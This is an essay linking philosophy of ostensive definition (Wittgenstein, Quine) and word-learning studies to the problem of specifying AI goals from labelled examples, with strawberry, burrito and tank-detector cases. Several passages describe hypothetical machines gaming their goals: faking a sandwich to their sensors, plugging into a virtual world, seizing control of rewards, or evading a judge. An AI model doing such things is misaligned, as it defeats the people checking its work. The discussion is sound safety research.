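# Ostensive definition and specifying AI goals from examples

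## What pointing at an example leaves open

An ostensive definition explains a term by pointing at one or more things it applies to. Someone points at a dog and says "dog", or holds out a paint card and says "this colour is called sepia". A verbal definition uses other words, which may need explaining in turn. Pointing can also leave the meaning unclear, even though it can seem to connect a word directly to the world. Anything a person can point at has a colour, a shape and a material, and belongs to many kinds at once, and the gesture looks much the same whichever of these the speaker has in mind.

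The problem also arises in artificial intelligence, because engineers often use examples to convey a task to a system. They label some examples as positive, meaning that they fall under the intended concept, and others as negative, meaning that they fall outside it. The system has to infer the concept from these labeled examples. Usually the examples fit several concepts, although the engineers intended only one, a situation called underdetermination.

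### Wittgenstein on pencils, nuts and chess pieces

In the *Blue Book*, notes dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether a person can misunderstand an ostensive definition. He invents the word "tove", points to a pencil and says "this is tove". A listener could take "tove" to mean "pencil", "round", "wooden", "hard" or "one".

Each of these readings translates "tove" into a word the listener already has, but Wittgenstein gives a second case to show that the puzzle also arises without translation. Someone points to an instrument the listener has never seen and says "This is a banjo". The listener may think of the word "guitar", or picture a similar instrument, or think of nothing at all. He is then told to pick a banjo from a collection of things. If he picks a banjo, we say he interpreted the word correctly, and if he picks some other stringed instrument,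 we say he took "banjo" to mean "string instrument". We judge his interpretation by what he picks, though we are inclined to assume that an act of interpretation lies behind the choice.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) returned to the problem with words that are harder to define by pointing. Suppose a teacher points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The learner may think that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. If the teacher instead wanted to name the group, the learner may take the name for a numeral. He could also take a person's name for the name of a colour, or even of a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concluded that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case."

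An obvious fix is to say what sort of thing the word names, as in "This *number* is called 'two'." That often works, but only if the learner understands "number", which can be misunderstood too. Wittgenstein still thinks explanation can end. He compares insisting that there is no last definition to insisting that a road has no last house because someone could always build another. The teacher needs the word "number" only if this learner, in these circumstances, would go wrong without it.

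A listener also can't settle what the speaker meant just by guessing that he was attending to the colour. Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number, and to say how he did it. People attending to a shape might trace the outline, or screw up their eyes so that the colour blurs. None of these acts by itself makes it true that someone means the shape, just as pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only within a game of chess. Even if a teacher had the same experiences every time he attended to a circle, and the learner shared them, the learner could still take the word "circle" differently, and this would show in what he pointed to when told to point to a circle.

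Wittgenstein thinks that pointing can work. He calls the definition of "two" by two nuts "perfectly exact", and he says that an ostensive definition explains a word's use when the learner already grasps the word's overall role. If I know that someone is explaining a colour word to me, "That is called 'sepia'" may be all I need. Similarly, showing someone a chess king and saying "This is the king" does not teach them how to use the piece unless they already know the rules and lack only the king's shape. The remark then succeeds because "the place is already prepared". The preparation need not consist of rules the learner could state. The same remark can help someone who picked up board games by watching, or a beginner who has played other games and knows what a piece in a game is.

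Wittgenstein does not object to negative examples either. He compares explaining "red" by pointing to something that is not red to explaining "modest" to a person with weak English by pointing to an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest. The method is ambiguous, but Wittgenstein does not count this against it, since ambiguity affects every kind of definition. He doubts only whether the method should still be called "definition".

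Wittgenstein distinguishes ostensive definition from what he calls ostensive *teaching*. He imagines a tribe whose whole language consists of a builder's calls for blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, which an assistant then brings. Adults train the children by pointing at a slab and saying "slab". He does not call this ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. The pointing helps the child understand only in combination with the rest of the training, and the same pointing with different training would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares it to a rod and lever that make a brake only when the rest of the mechanism is there.

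The distinction roughly applies to machines. An image classifier that starts from random settings and learns only from labelled pictures is closer to the builder's child than to the chess player asking about an unfamiliar piece. A system that has already learned from a great deal of text may have something like a prepared place for a new word, but it may not be the place the teacher assumes.

### Quine's rabbit

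The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that the problem goes deeper than misunderstanding. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who must translate the language of a people no outsider has contacted, without interpreters, dictionaries or related languages. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

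The linguist cannot learn much more by listening alone. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one of them at a time, so the linguist never hears "Animal" and "Rabbit" on the same occasion. He cannot tell that the speaker would have accepted "Animal" every time a rabbit appeared. To find that out, he has to offer the sentences himself and note whether the speaker agrees.

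For this he needs the words for yes and no, and he cannot trust gestures, which differ between peoples. Suppose he keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" in reply to his questions. He can repeat the speaker's remarks, and if the usual response is "Evet", it probably means yes. He can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which the speaker accepts more calmly. These tests give him a working hypothesis, which he can drop if everything afterwards goes badly.

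The linguist now asks "Gavagai?" in one situation after another. The speaker assents when a rabbit is in view and dissents when there is none, just as an English speaker would if asked "Rabbit?". Quine says the two sentences have the same *stimulus meaning*, which means that the same sensory stimulations would prompt assent to both, and the same ones would prompt dissent. He refers to stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough counterfeit rabbit would also prompt assent. The linguist has now translated the sentence about as well as anyone could.

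The linguist has not yet translated the *term* "gavagai". It might apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Showing him more rabbits does not help him decide, because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always found together. The speaker would say yes and no in the same cases on every reading. Careful pointing does not help either, since a finger aimed at the ear is also aimed at a rabbit and at a stage of a rabbit.

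The linguist might try a cleverer question. He points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks "Is this the same gavagai as that?" An ear and a foot are different parts, so a yes would seem to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But to ask the question he must already have decided which local expression means "is the same as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* spells out what happens if he decided wrongly. Two translations of the language can differ on both expressions at once and still predict the same replies:

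| | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| the expression for sameness | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as |
| reply when he points to the ear and foot of one rabbit | yes | yes |
| reply when he points to the ears of two rabbits | no | no |

Questions such as "one gavagai or two?" have the same problem, since they depend on how the linguist has translated the number words and plurals. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have tried to construct a version that avoids it. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard reply that a translator can always adjust something else to compensate, however unnatural the result looks. The argument also applies within English. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) describes Quine's claim as one about ordinary talk, in which the word "rabbit" could divide its reference over rabbits, their temporal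 slices or their undetached parts with little effect on which sentences count as true.

### Two different gaps

Quine concluded that no fact settles which of several rival objects a term refers to. This *indeterminacy of reference* is stronger than underdetermination, where there is a right answer but the evidence fails to single it out.

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had shown only that rival translations can fit the evidence, not that there is no fact about which one is right. Chomsky's target was Quine's wider thesis that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate too, but the objection also applies to Quine's rabbit example. Chomsky argued that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, and that rival theories fit any body of data. Nobody infers from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently.

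Quine replied that translation has the ordinary gap and a second one. Two translators who agree on every physical fact can still translate the speaker differently, each in a way that fits everything the speaker is disposed to say. Quine held that if the physical facts don't settle which translation is right, there is no fact to be settled. The reply is a good one for readers who agree with him that the only relevant facts are observable behaviour and the dispositions behind it. A reader who thinks that something else helps to fix reference, such as what goes on in the speaker's brain, can accept everything Quine says about the rabbits and still side with Chomsky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Quine did not think translation was impossible in practice. Translators have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit".

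The two gaps have very different consequences for anyone who teaches by examples. Suppose a system has seen fifty photographs of real strawberries, all labelled positive. The photographs fit both "strawberry" and "thing that looks like a strawberry", which includes plastic ones, so the choice between the two concepts is underdetermined in the ordinary way. Real and plastic strawberries differ in the world, since only real ones rot and are food. The person who chose the photographs wanted only real ones, and a photograph of a plastic strawberry labelled negative would separate the two concepts.

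No example could distinguish strawberries from undetached strawberry parts, but this makes little practical difference, because a machine that delivers an undetached part of a strawberry has delivered the strawberry. If it counted the parts separately and stopped after one strawberry when asked for five, its owner would see the mistake and could correct it like any other. The rival readings that cause practical trouble are those that would lead the machine to act differently in some situation the examples left out.

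### How learners succeed anyway

Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must rely on something besides the examples. Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much examples leave open, using the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

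Quine answers in his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some prior standard of similarity, all stimuli would be equally alike, and no creature could form a habit. On this account, a child who has seen green emeralds expects more emeralds to be green because green things, unlike grue things, strike the child as alike.

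This explains why teaching by pointing works between people. Teacher and child judge similarity in similar ways, so the child's natural guess tends to be the concept the teacher meant. Quine's linguist also relies on this likeness. Quine remarks that the linguist, in settling on "rabbit", takes for granted that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Pointing might not work with a machine, because the assumption that it is enough like us needs some other support.

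Quine thought that children learn the difference between an object, such as a table, and a stuff, such as water, by learning the grammar for counting. English marks the difference by using "a", "another" and the plural with "table" but not with "water". Quine held that a child who has not mastered this grammar does not yet have the idea of *one* table. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (1991), Soja, Carey and Spelke tested this with two-year-olds, many of whom used hardly any of that grammar.

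The experimenters showed each child something unfamiliar and gave it a made-up name. In the object trials, they named a solid object, such as a copper plumbing fitting they called a "blicket". The child then chose either a plastic fitting of the same shape or several pieces of copper as the blicket. In the substance trials, they named a quantity of something like hair gel or hand cream. The child then chose between a different substance in the original arrangement and the original substance in a new arrangement, with a different number of piles. A child who always generalised by whatever feature stood out, such as shape, should have made the same kind of choice in both sorts of trial.

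The children treated objects and substances differently. The clearest figures come from the second experiment, which tested 24 children aged about two and 24 aged about two and a half. The younger group chose the match in shape and number on 89% of object trials but only 32% of substance trials, and the older group on 91% and 16%. Guessing would give 50%. The first experiment had found a similar result, but its objects had striking shapes and its substances were in plain blobs, which might have explained it. The second used simple objects and elaborately shaped piles, and the two-year-olds' choices hardly changed.

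Grammar made little difference. Half the children heard helpful phrases such as "a blicket" or "some stad", and the rest heard "my blicket" and "my stad", but the helpful phrases had no significant effect. Among the two-year-olds, how well they used the relevant grammar in their own speech was almost unrelated to how sharply they separated the two sorts of trial. The older group showed a small correlation (0.34). A third experiment tested whether toddlers just prefer whole things to pieces. When 12 two-year-olds were asked which item they wanted to play with, and nothing was named, they chose the whole object 65% of the time. This preference is too weak to account for the 89%.

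This is strong evidence against Quine's account of how children acquire the distinction. It also counts against the idea of a single fixed scale of similarity, since the children relied on shape for one sort of thing and largely ignored it for the other. It does not show that the distinction is innate, because two-year-olds have already had time to learn about solid and non-solid things. Nor does it resolve the indeterminacy of reference. The wrong choice in the object trials was a set of detached pieces, and an experimenter cannot offer a child an undetached part without also offering the whole object.

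Soja and colleagues also report that, in Soja's earlier work, children of two and a half picked the object of the right shape only 73% of the time when the wrong choice was another whole object, of the same material but a different shape. They conclude that toddlers know early on that "blicket" names whole objects of some kind, but don't yet have good ways of telling which properties define that kind. In Wittgenstein's terms, the children have a place prepared for the word, but its boundaries are still vague.

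### The strawberry task

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, has a standard illustration of the same difficulty. It comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about alignment in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* asks how to communicate a goal such as "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either" to an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's.

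A discussion below the entry defines a concept as something that sorts states of the world, or of part of it, into positive and negative instances, either sharply or by degrees. It defines a *goal concept* as one that sorts them into those that fulfil the system's task and those that do not. For an agent that stops once the outcome is good enough, the goal concept picks out the set of worlds the agent tries to bring about. The more general notion is a utility function, which scores outcomes instead of dividing them in two. Here the goal concept has to include outcomes in which Sally, who is to receive the strawberry, has an edible one, and exclude those in which she has a plastic or poisonous one.

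The task is deliberately narrow. It leaves out how the system gets the strawberry, so another part of the design has to deal with plans that involve mugging someone for it. It leaves out side effects, so nobody has to specify everything people value that a side effect might damage. It also leaves out philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean, including Quine's undetached parts. People have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is, at least while nobody is trying to fool them. The task is to convey that idea to the system, and the central problem is ruling out the plastic strawberry.

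Arbital calls showing the system real strawberries through a webcam the obvious approach. This is still ostensive definition, but with a camera and a long causal chain between the fruit and the label. One participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could think clearly about the problem without at least a rough model of the whole system, including what a goal is inside it. The reply was that the question makes good sense for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but that in a neural network trained by reinforcement the notion of a separate goal is "more ephemeral". This concession matters because, if no identifiable part of a network holds its goal concept, its makers have to watch what it picks to find out what it learned, much as the man who said "This is a banjo" had to do with his listener.

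## How wide a boundary to draw around the examples

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) made one of the earliest proposals for giving a powerful machine its goal through examples. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard added some safeguards, such as a warning against maximising average happiness, because that might reward a machine for behaviour that killed unhappy people.

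Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an earlier version of the objection, with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2006) replied that once people can build a superintelligent machine, they will also be able to build one that recognises expressions better than they do, and that tiny pictures will not fool it.

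Yudkowsky answered in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether both count as smiles. Suppose the training data has three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. If the machine later comes across a molecular smiley face, one concept that fits the data includes it and another does not, as with the plastic strawberry. The machine will learn one or the other depending on how it generalises, whether or not that is the concept people wanted. Hibbard was probably right that a very capable machine would notice the difference between a molecule and a face, but nothing in the labels shows that this difference matters.

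A boundary that is too wide does more harm when the concept is a machine's goal than when it is only used to sort photographs. A photo classifier might never encounter a molecular smile. A machine that tries to produce as many smiles as possible is much more likely to find one because, as Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* points out, the same matter can make far more tiny smiles than whole smiling people.

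### How people narrow a word

People often draw a boundary of sensible width after a few positive examples and no negative ones. Someone who hears one Dalmatian called a "fep" will probably guess that the word means "dog". After three Dalmatians the guess shifts to "Dalmatian", although "dog" still fits everything. The psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), explain the shift by what they call the size principle. If a concept *h* has |*h*| members, and someone draws *n* positive examples from it at random, then

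P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*

as long as every example falls under *h*. Otherwise the probability is zero. Imagine a kennel with 50 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians. If "fep" means "Dalmatian", the first example is 10 times as likely to be that particular Dalmatian as it would be if "fep" meant "dog". After three examples the factor is 1,000. A learner may start out strongly expecting new words to name ordinary kinds such as dogs, but a factor of 1,000 can outweigh that expectation.

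The formula depends on the random draw. If a teacher labels whatever animal walks past, three Dalmatians in a row show only that Dalmatians are common nearby.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction by asking 22 students to pick out all the "feps", a word from a puppet's language, from 24 photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian (or one green pepper, or one yellow truck) labeled as a fep, the students chose 76% of the other members of its everyday category, such as dogs of other breeds. After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. After seeing three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91%, so extra examples can widen the meaning people give a word as well as narrow it.

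Children aged three and four showed a similar pattern with toys. In one experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum named a single toy three times for some children and named three toys once each for others. Both groups heard the word three times, but only the children who saw three toys of the same specific type narrowed its meaning. They seem to consider how many examples they see, not just how often they hear the word.

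Spencer (2011) and three colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Three Dalmatians side by side invite comparison, which draws attention to the spots and makes them easier to remember. If that is all that happens, showing the pictures one after another should remove the effect. It reversed it:

| Share of other members of the ordinary kind chosen | After one example | After several very similar examples |
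|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, 22 adults | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children choosing freely | 31% | 13% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children answering yes or no, equal naming | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer's group, pictures shown together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer's group, pictures shown in turn | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer's group, six pictures shown in turn in one place | 40% | 52% |

But the two teams' procedures also differed in other ways. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing of the pictures, the order of the trials, their grouping and the made-up words. Only the order of the trials reliably made a difference. When the one-example trials came first, people interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples than after one, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether they saw the pictures together or one at a time.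 When the three-example trials came first, this effect vanished or reversed slightly.

Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three green peppers treat the single pepper as a fourth. This fits how rarely people in those experiments made broad choices after one example. It doesn't explain why the results were the same whether the later pepper had the same made-up name or a new one, and Lewis and Frank call their account of the reversal speculative. Still, the results favor the size principle over the comparison account. They also cite earlier experiments in which people narrowed a word only if an informative teacher had chosen the examples, as the random-draw assumption would suggest.

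A fixed radius of visual similarity around the examples seems to be a poor model of how people decide where a word stops. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data, using eight trained image-recognition networks to measure how far each test picture was from the average of the examples. People were more likely to extend the word to closer pictures. But after seeing three Dalmatians, they extended it to only 1.1% of the more distant relatives, such as other animals, compared with 77.5% after seeing three different animals, although the distances differed only modestly. Vera tested only one similarity measure in detail, so a subtler one might do better.

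### Odd numbers, primes or a bare list

Arbital illustrates the choice of boundary with numbers. A learner asks about seven of them, and the teacher says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. Suppose that the possible numbers run from 1 to 100 and that the learner considers only four concepts. Suppose also that it has a simplicity prior, a starting preference for concepts with short descriptions. The prior weights below are only illustrative:

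| Concept | Members | Prior weight | Simplicity alone | Simplicity and size principle | Equal priors and size principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd numbers | 50 | 1 | 73% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1/4 | 18% | 40% | 3% |
| primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1/8 | 9% | 55% | 9% |
| only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1/1024 | 0.1% | 4% | 87% |

Each percentage is a concept's prior weight, multiplied by (1/|*h*|)^4 when the size principle applies, then divided by the total for all the concepts. To find the chance that a new number is a positive example, the learner adds up the percentages of the concepts that include it. With simplicity alone, 97 has a 73% chance. With the size principle, 97 has a 0.2% chance, 9 has 41% and 7 has 96%.

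With equal priors, the learner mostly concludes that the teacher meant only the four numbers it has already seen. Xu and Tenenbaum make the general point that if every possible set of objects starts out equally likely, the size principle always favours the set containing just the examples, so the learner never generalises. The learner needs an unequal prior to get beyond the examples, and the size principle then keeps it from generalising too far.

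In Arbital's version, though, the learner chose which numbers to ask about, so the four positives are not a random draw. A teacher thinking of all odd numbers would have given the same seven answers, so the size principle doesn't apply and the probability of "odd numbers" stays at 73%.

A *conservative concept* is a fairly simple concept that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible. Here "primes from 3 to 19" would qualify, but the bare list would not, because it isn't simple. Someone using the size principle chooses a narrow concept because they think the teacher probably meant it, whereas someone choosing a conservative concept may think the teacher probably meant something wider but worry that accepting the wrong thing could be disastrous.

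Language models do not always narrow a concept as people do. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gave five models lists of numbers from 1 to 100 and asked whether the program that produced each list would also produce some other number. After 93, 43, 83 and 53, people mostly expect numbers ending in 3, but GPT-4o did not clearly prefer these to other odd numbers. None of the five models narrowed strongly by default. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as being odd or a power of two, the models narrowed more, and GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. All five models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about how current ones behave. But they do show that a model can know the relevant properties and still not use them to narrow a concept unless someone lists them.

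### The burrito problem

Arbital's *burrito problem* closely resembles the strawberry task. A machine has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its makers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest concept that separates the two groups need not exclude poisoned burritos, because none of the five negative examples was one.

The makers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it a negative example. The machine might then learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If they add ricin, the machine might use radioactive iodine. Each negative example rules out the concepts that include it, but the makers have to think of every poison beforehand, including any that nobody has discovered.

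A conservative concept relies more heavily on the positive examples. The five burritos contain no poison, so a concept that stays close to them should exclude ricin even if nobody mentioned it. It must still be wide enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the others at the molecular level. If the makers forget to show some harmless variation, such as a bean filling, the machine will needlessly avoid it, but that is usually a much less serious mistake than making a poisonous burrito.

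The boundary has to go around burritos rather than pictures of them. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one to a camera, so a concept defined over images cannot separate the two. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around whatever caused the images, as represented in the machine's model of the world.

It is hard to draw a boundary that excludes fakes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a machine that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. The machine could fool its sensors by holding a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and putting a rock of the right weight on the scale. Taylor et al. suggest describing the situation in a way that predicts what the machine would observe later, and comparing that description with one of a known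 real sandwich. The photograph would then fail, because moving the camera would expose it. But the machine could also plug its sensors into a virtual world that faked all later observations. To prevent this, Taylor et al. suggest also requiring that the description change only slowly, since just before entering the virtual world the machine could still have seen that there was no sandwich. They call this plausible but do not work it out formally.

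Arbital extends the idea from outcomes to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, instead of designing tiny machines to assemble one. In another example, a machine watches human players move in a game and designs a character to push a box across a room. The character could fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground. If an unusual step has real advantages, the machine can flag it for the user to check before acting.

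Conservatism does not make a bad goal good. Under the smiling-faces proposal, a conservative AI might aim only for smiles on real people who feel pleasure, produced by familiar means, but Arbital notes that heroin is one of those means.

### Is this only a cautious classifier?

In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one participant asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Another suggested training one with a formula that penalizes false positives 100 times as much as false negatives and also penalizes complexity. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty is how to do it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways that its makers don't know about. In that case, the machine can't find their intended meaning by looking for the simplest fit, and has to stay very close to the positive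 examples.

The number example supports him. All four concepts classify the seven numbers correctly, so each has a false-positive rate of zero on the training data, and multiplying that rate by 100 changes nothing. The complexity penalty then selects "odd numbers", the widest of the four.

The participant was partly right, because a heavy penalty does help if the learner spreads its belief over several concepts that disagree about new cases. When a wrong yes is penalized 100 times as heavily as a wrong no, the learner should say yes only if it is more than about 99% sure. With the simplicity weights alone, it is 99.9% sure of 7, 91% sure of 9 and 73% sure of 97, so it accepts 7 and rejects the other two. In all, it accepts exactly the primes from 3 to 19. If it also applied the size principle, its confidence in 7 would drop to 96%, and it would accept only the four numbers it had already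 seen.

Taylor et al. similarly suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. In their example, a machine sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make, and the smallest concept would include only the 10,000 originals. They also consider training one system to make screwdrivers and another to distinguish them from the originals. This might fail because the second system could detect a slight difference in the shade of paint when the first had no way of mixing the original shade. They leave open whether there is a single natural notion of a conservative concept between the simplest and the smallest.

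Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, start from an older result about when a cautious learner can avoid all false positives. It can do so only if, for any labelled examples, one concept that fits them lies inside all the others that fit. Rectangles have this property. If a safe burrito is one whose salt and temperature both fall within certain ranges, the smallest rectangle around the positive examples never includes an unsafe burrito. The property fails if the only candidates are "primes from 3 to 19" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19 except 7". Only the first includes 7 and only the second includes 9, so neither lies inside the other, and choosing either risks a false positive.

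Sharma and Sun study cases in which the things being classified respond to the boundary. When a school publishes an admission cutoff, students just below it try to reach it. If the published rule has a false positive, anyone who can reach that point may move there, so a single mistake can affect many applicants. Conservative rules work well in this setting, and under some conditions a list of known positives is enough, because students can move to a point on the list. A machine that has to make a new burrito can't rely on such a list. But a planner searching for the easiest thing that counts as a burrito is like those students, and the mistakes it can reach matter more than the average error rate. Guaranteeing no false positives also requires correct labels and a set of candidate concepts that includes the true one, which nobody can promise for "safe burrito".

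### A judge that can be run

Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, thought people in the debate were mixing up two situations. In one, people hope the machine will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In the other, they have a procedure they can actually run to judge whether something is a burrito, and "burrito" means whatever that procedure would accept given enough time. He felt hopeless about the first. In the second, a machine that can learn the idea "definitely a burrito" will earn high rewards by making things that fit it, so it has a reason to be cautious without anyone designing a special kind of concept.

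Yudkowsky doubted that building such a judge was the easier task. The judge would seem to need an ideal standard covering every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. Staying close to some sample burritos seems much simpler. The machine might also seize control of the rewards or use a poison that the judge's builders did not know about.

Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the machine making the burritos. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing power to check each one as the machine used to make it, and still use only half as much in total. He wasn't sure this would be enough, and called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach. One reason a modest advantage might not be enough, given by Taylor et al., is that copying a novel can be easier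 than detecting the copying, so a judge can be cleverer than the machine and still miss what it did.

Christiano's distinction shows that conservative concepts are most useful for properties that nobody knows how to test for, or that nobody has thought to test for. If a reliable test for poison exists, running it makes more sense than guessing from five examples.

### What a narrow boundary costs

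A conservative machine will reject many things that people would accept. This hardly matters if the task is to make one burrito, because an ordinary burrito will do. It matters much more if the task is to find a new medicine, because the best one may look unlike anything in the examples.

The positive examples may also share features that have nothing to do with the concept. If all five burritos came on white plates, a narrow concept might require a white plate. In the number example, nobody can tell whether the limit of 19 is part of what the teacher meant or just the highest odd number the learner happened to ask about. The problem is worse when the shared feature is a defect. If all five burritos contain traces of a pesticide that nobody noticed, making new burritos close to the examples does not rule out the pesticide.

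Trainers can deal with the white plates by varying them, just as three breeds of dog led Xu and Tenenbaum's students to a wider concept than three Dalmatians did. To do this well, they need to know which features are harmless to vary. Varied examples can also widen the concept to include combinations nobody intended, such as two ingredients that are safe separately but dangerous together.

Finally, a machine can search for extreme cases inside the boundary. Yudkowsky argued that the smiling-faces proposal would fail even if the machine learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard accepted a similar objection to his own proposal, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about tiny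 smiley faces, which he now called moot.

Arbital acknowledges that even a simple and conservative concept could contain some dangerous instances, and that a strong enough search might find them. One suggested remedy is to treat a case as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search was selecting for. The cheapest possible burrito, for example, would count as suspicious because nothing else inside the boundary is as cheap. One difficulty Arbital mentions is that anything the machine plans is already special in one way, because the machine planned it.

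## Finding rival readings of the labels and asking about them

Machine-learning researchers have long illustrated a real problem with a fable about a neural network built to spot enemy tanks hidden in a forest. Its makers trained it on photographs with and without tanks, and it seemed to work. But they had taken all the tank photographs on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

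A person looking at those photographs could see that the makers might have meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses the story to introduce the *ambiguous induction*, a set of labelled examples that a person could have chosen to convey more than one plausible concept. This is narrower than underdetermination, because nobody would try to teach most of the concepts that fit, such as "grue". A person who noticed the ambiguity could ask which concept the makers meant, or show them a tank on a cloudy day and ask for a label. Using a conservative concept that includes only tanks on sunny days would avoid the need to ask, but it would be of little use on cloudy days.

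### Why checking the edge cases does not help

Many learning systems already request human labels for the cases they classify with the least confidence. This reduces the number of labels needed when the system has learned the right general concept and only needs to find its exact boundary.

The tank detector has learned to classify photographs by brightness instead of by whether they show a tank. Suppose it scores brightness from 0 to 100, and all the cloudy photographs score below 40 and all the sunny ones above 60. Its classification is least certain at 50, so it generates a random field of pixels at that brightness for the user to label. The user sees only noise and labels it "not a tank". The same happens at 55 and 58, so the detector's threshold for a tank moves up to about 60. The user has labeled every image correctly, but the labels have only made the wrong concept more precise.

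A single photograph of a tank at dusk would have exposed the mistake. The detector would not select one for labeling, because it classifies dark pictures as containing no tanks with high confidence. Its uncertainty is only about where the brightness boundary lies, not about whether brightness is the right concept.

Arbital suggests some ways to notice that a second concept fits the labels. A system could generate random instances of the concept it has learned and check whether anything distinguishes them from the real positive examples. If the system was meant to recognize tanks but learned to recognize brightness, its instances could be bright noise. The real examples would then differ by containing tanks, but also by containing trees. The system could also block the concept it has already learned and try to learn a different one from the same labels.

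### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a working method close to the idea of blocking a concept. One of its motivating examples is a set of chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the patients already had a thin chest drain to treat the condition. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

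They explain the method with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort these by animal and another by background, and both would be right every time. The method also needs some unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier, including some cows on sand. It trains one network with a shared part, which extracts features from each picture, and several "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Training tries to minimise

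errors on labelled pictures + λ₁ × dependence between heads + λ₂ × imbalance

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms. The error term makes every head fit the labels. The dependence term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. If both heads go by background, each prediction reveals the other completely, so the penalty is high. If one goes by animal and the other by background, and all four combinations are equally common, neither prediction reveals anything about the other and the penalty is zero.

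Mutual information penalises two heads that use the same feature, even if they always give opposite labels, because each label can be predicted from the other. Rewarding disagreement would be simpler, but it would also reward a pair in which one head classifies the unlabelled pictures by background and the other always gives the opposite label. The imbalance term stops a head from labelling every new picture a cow.

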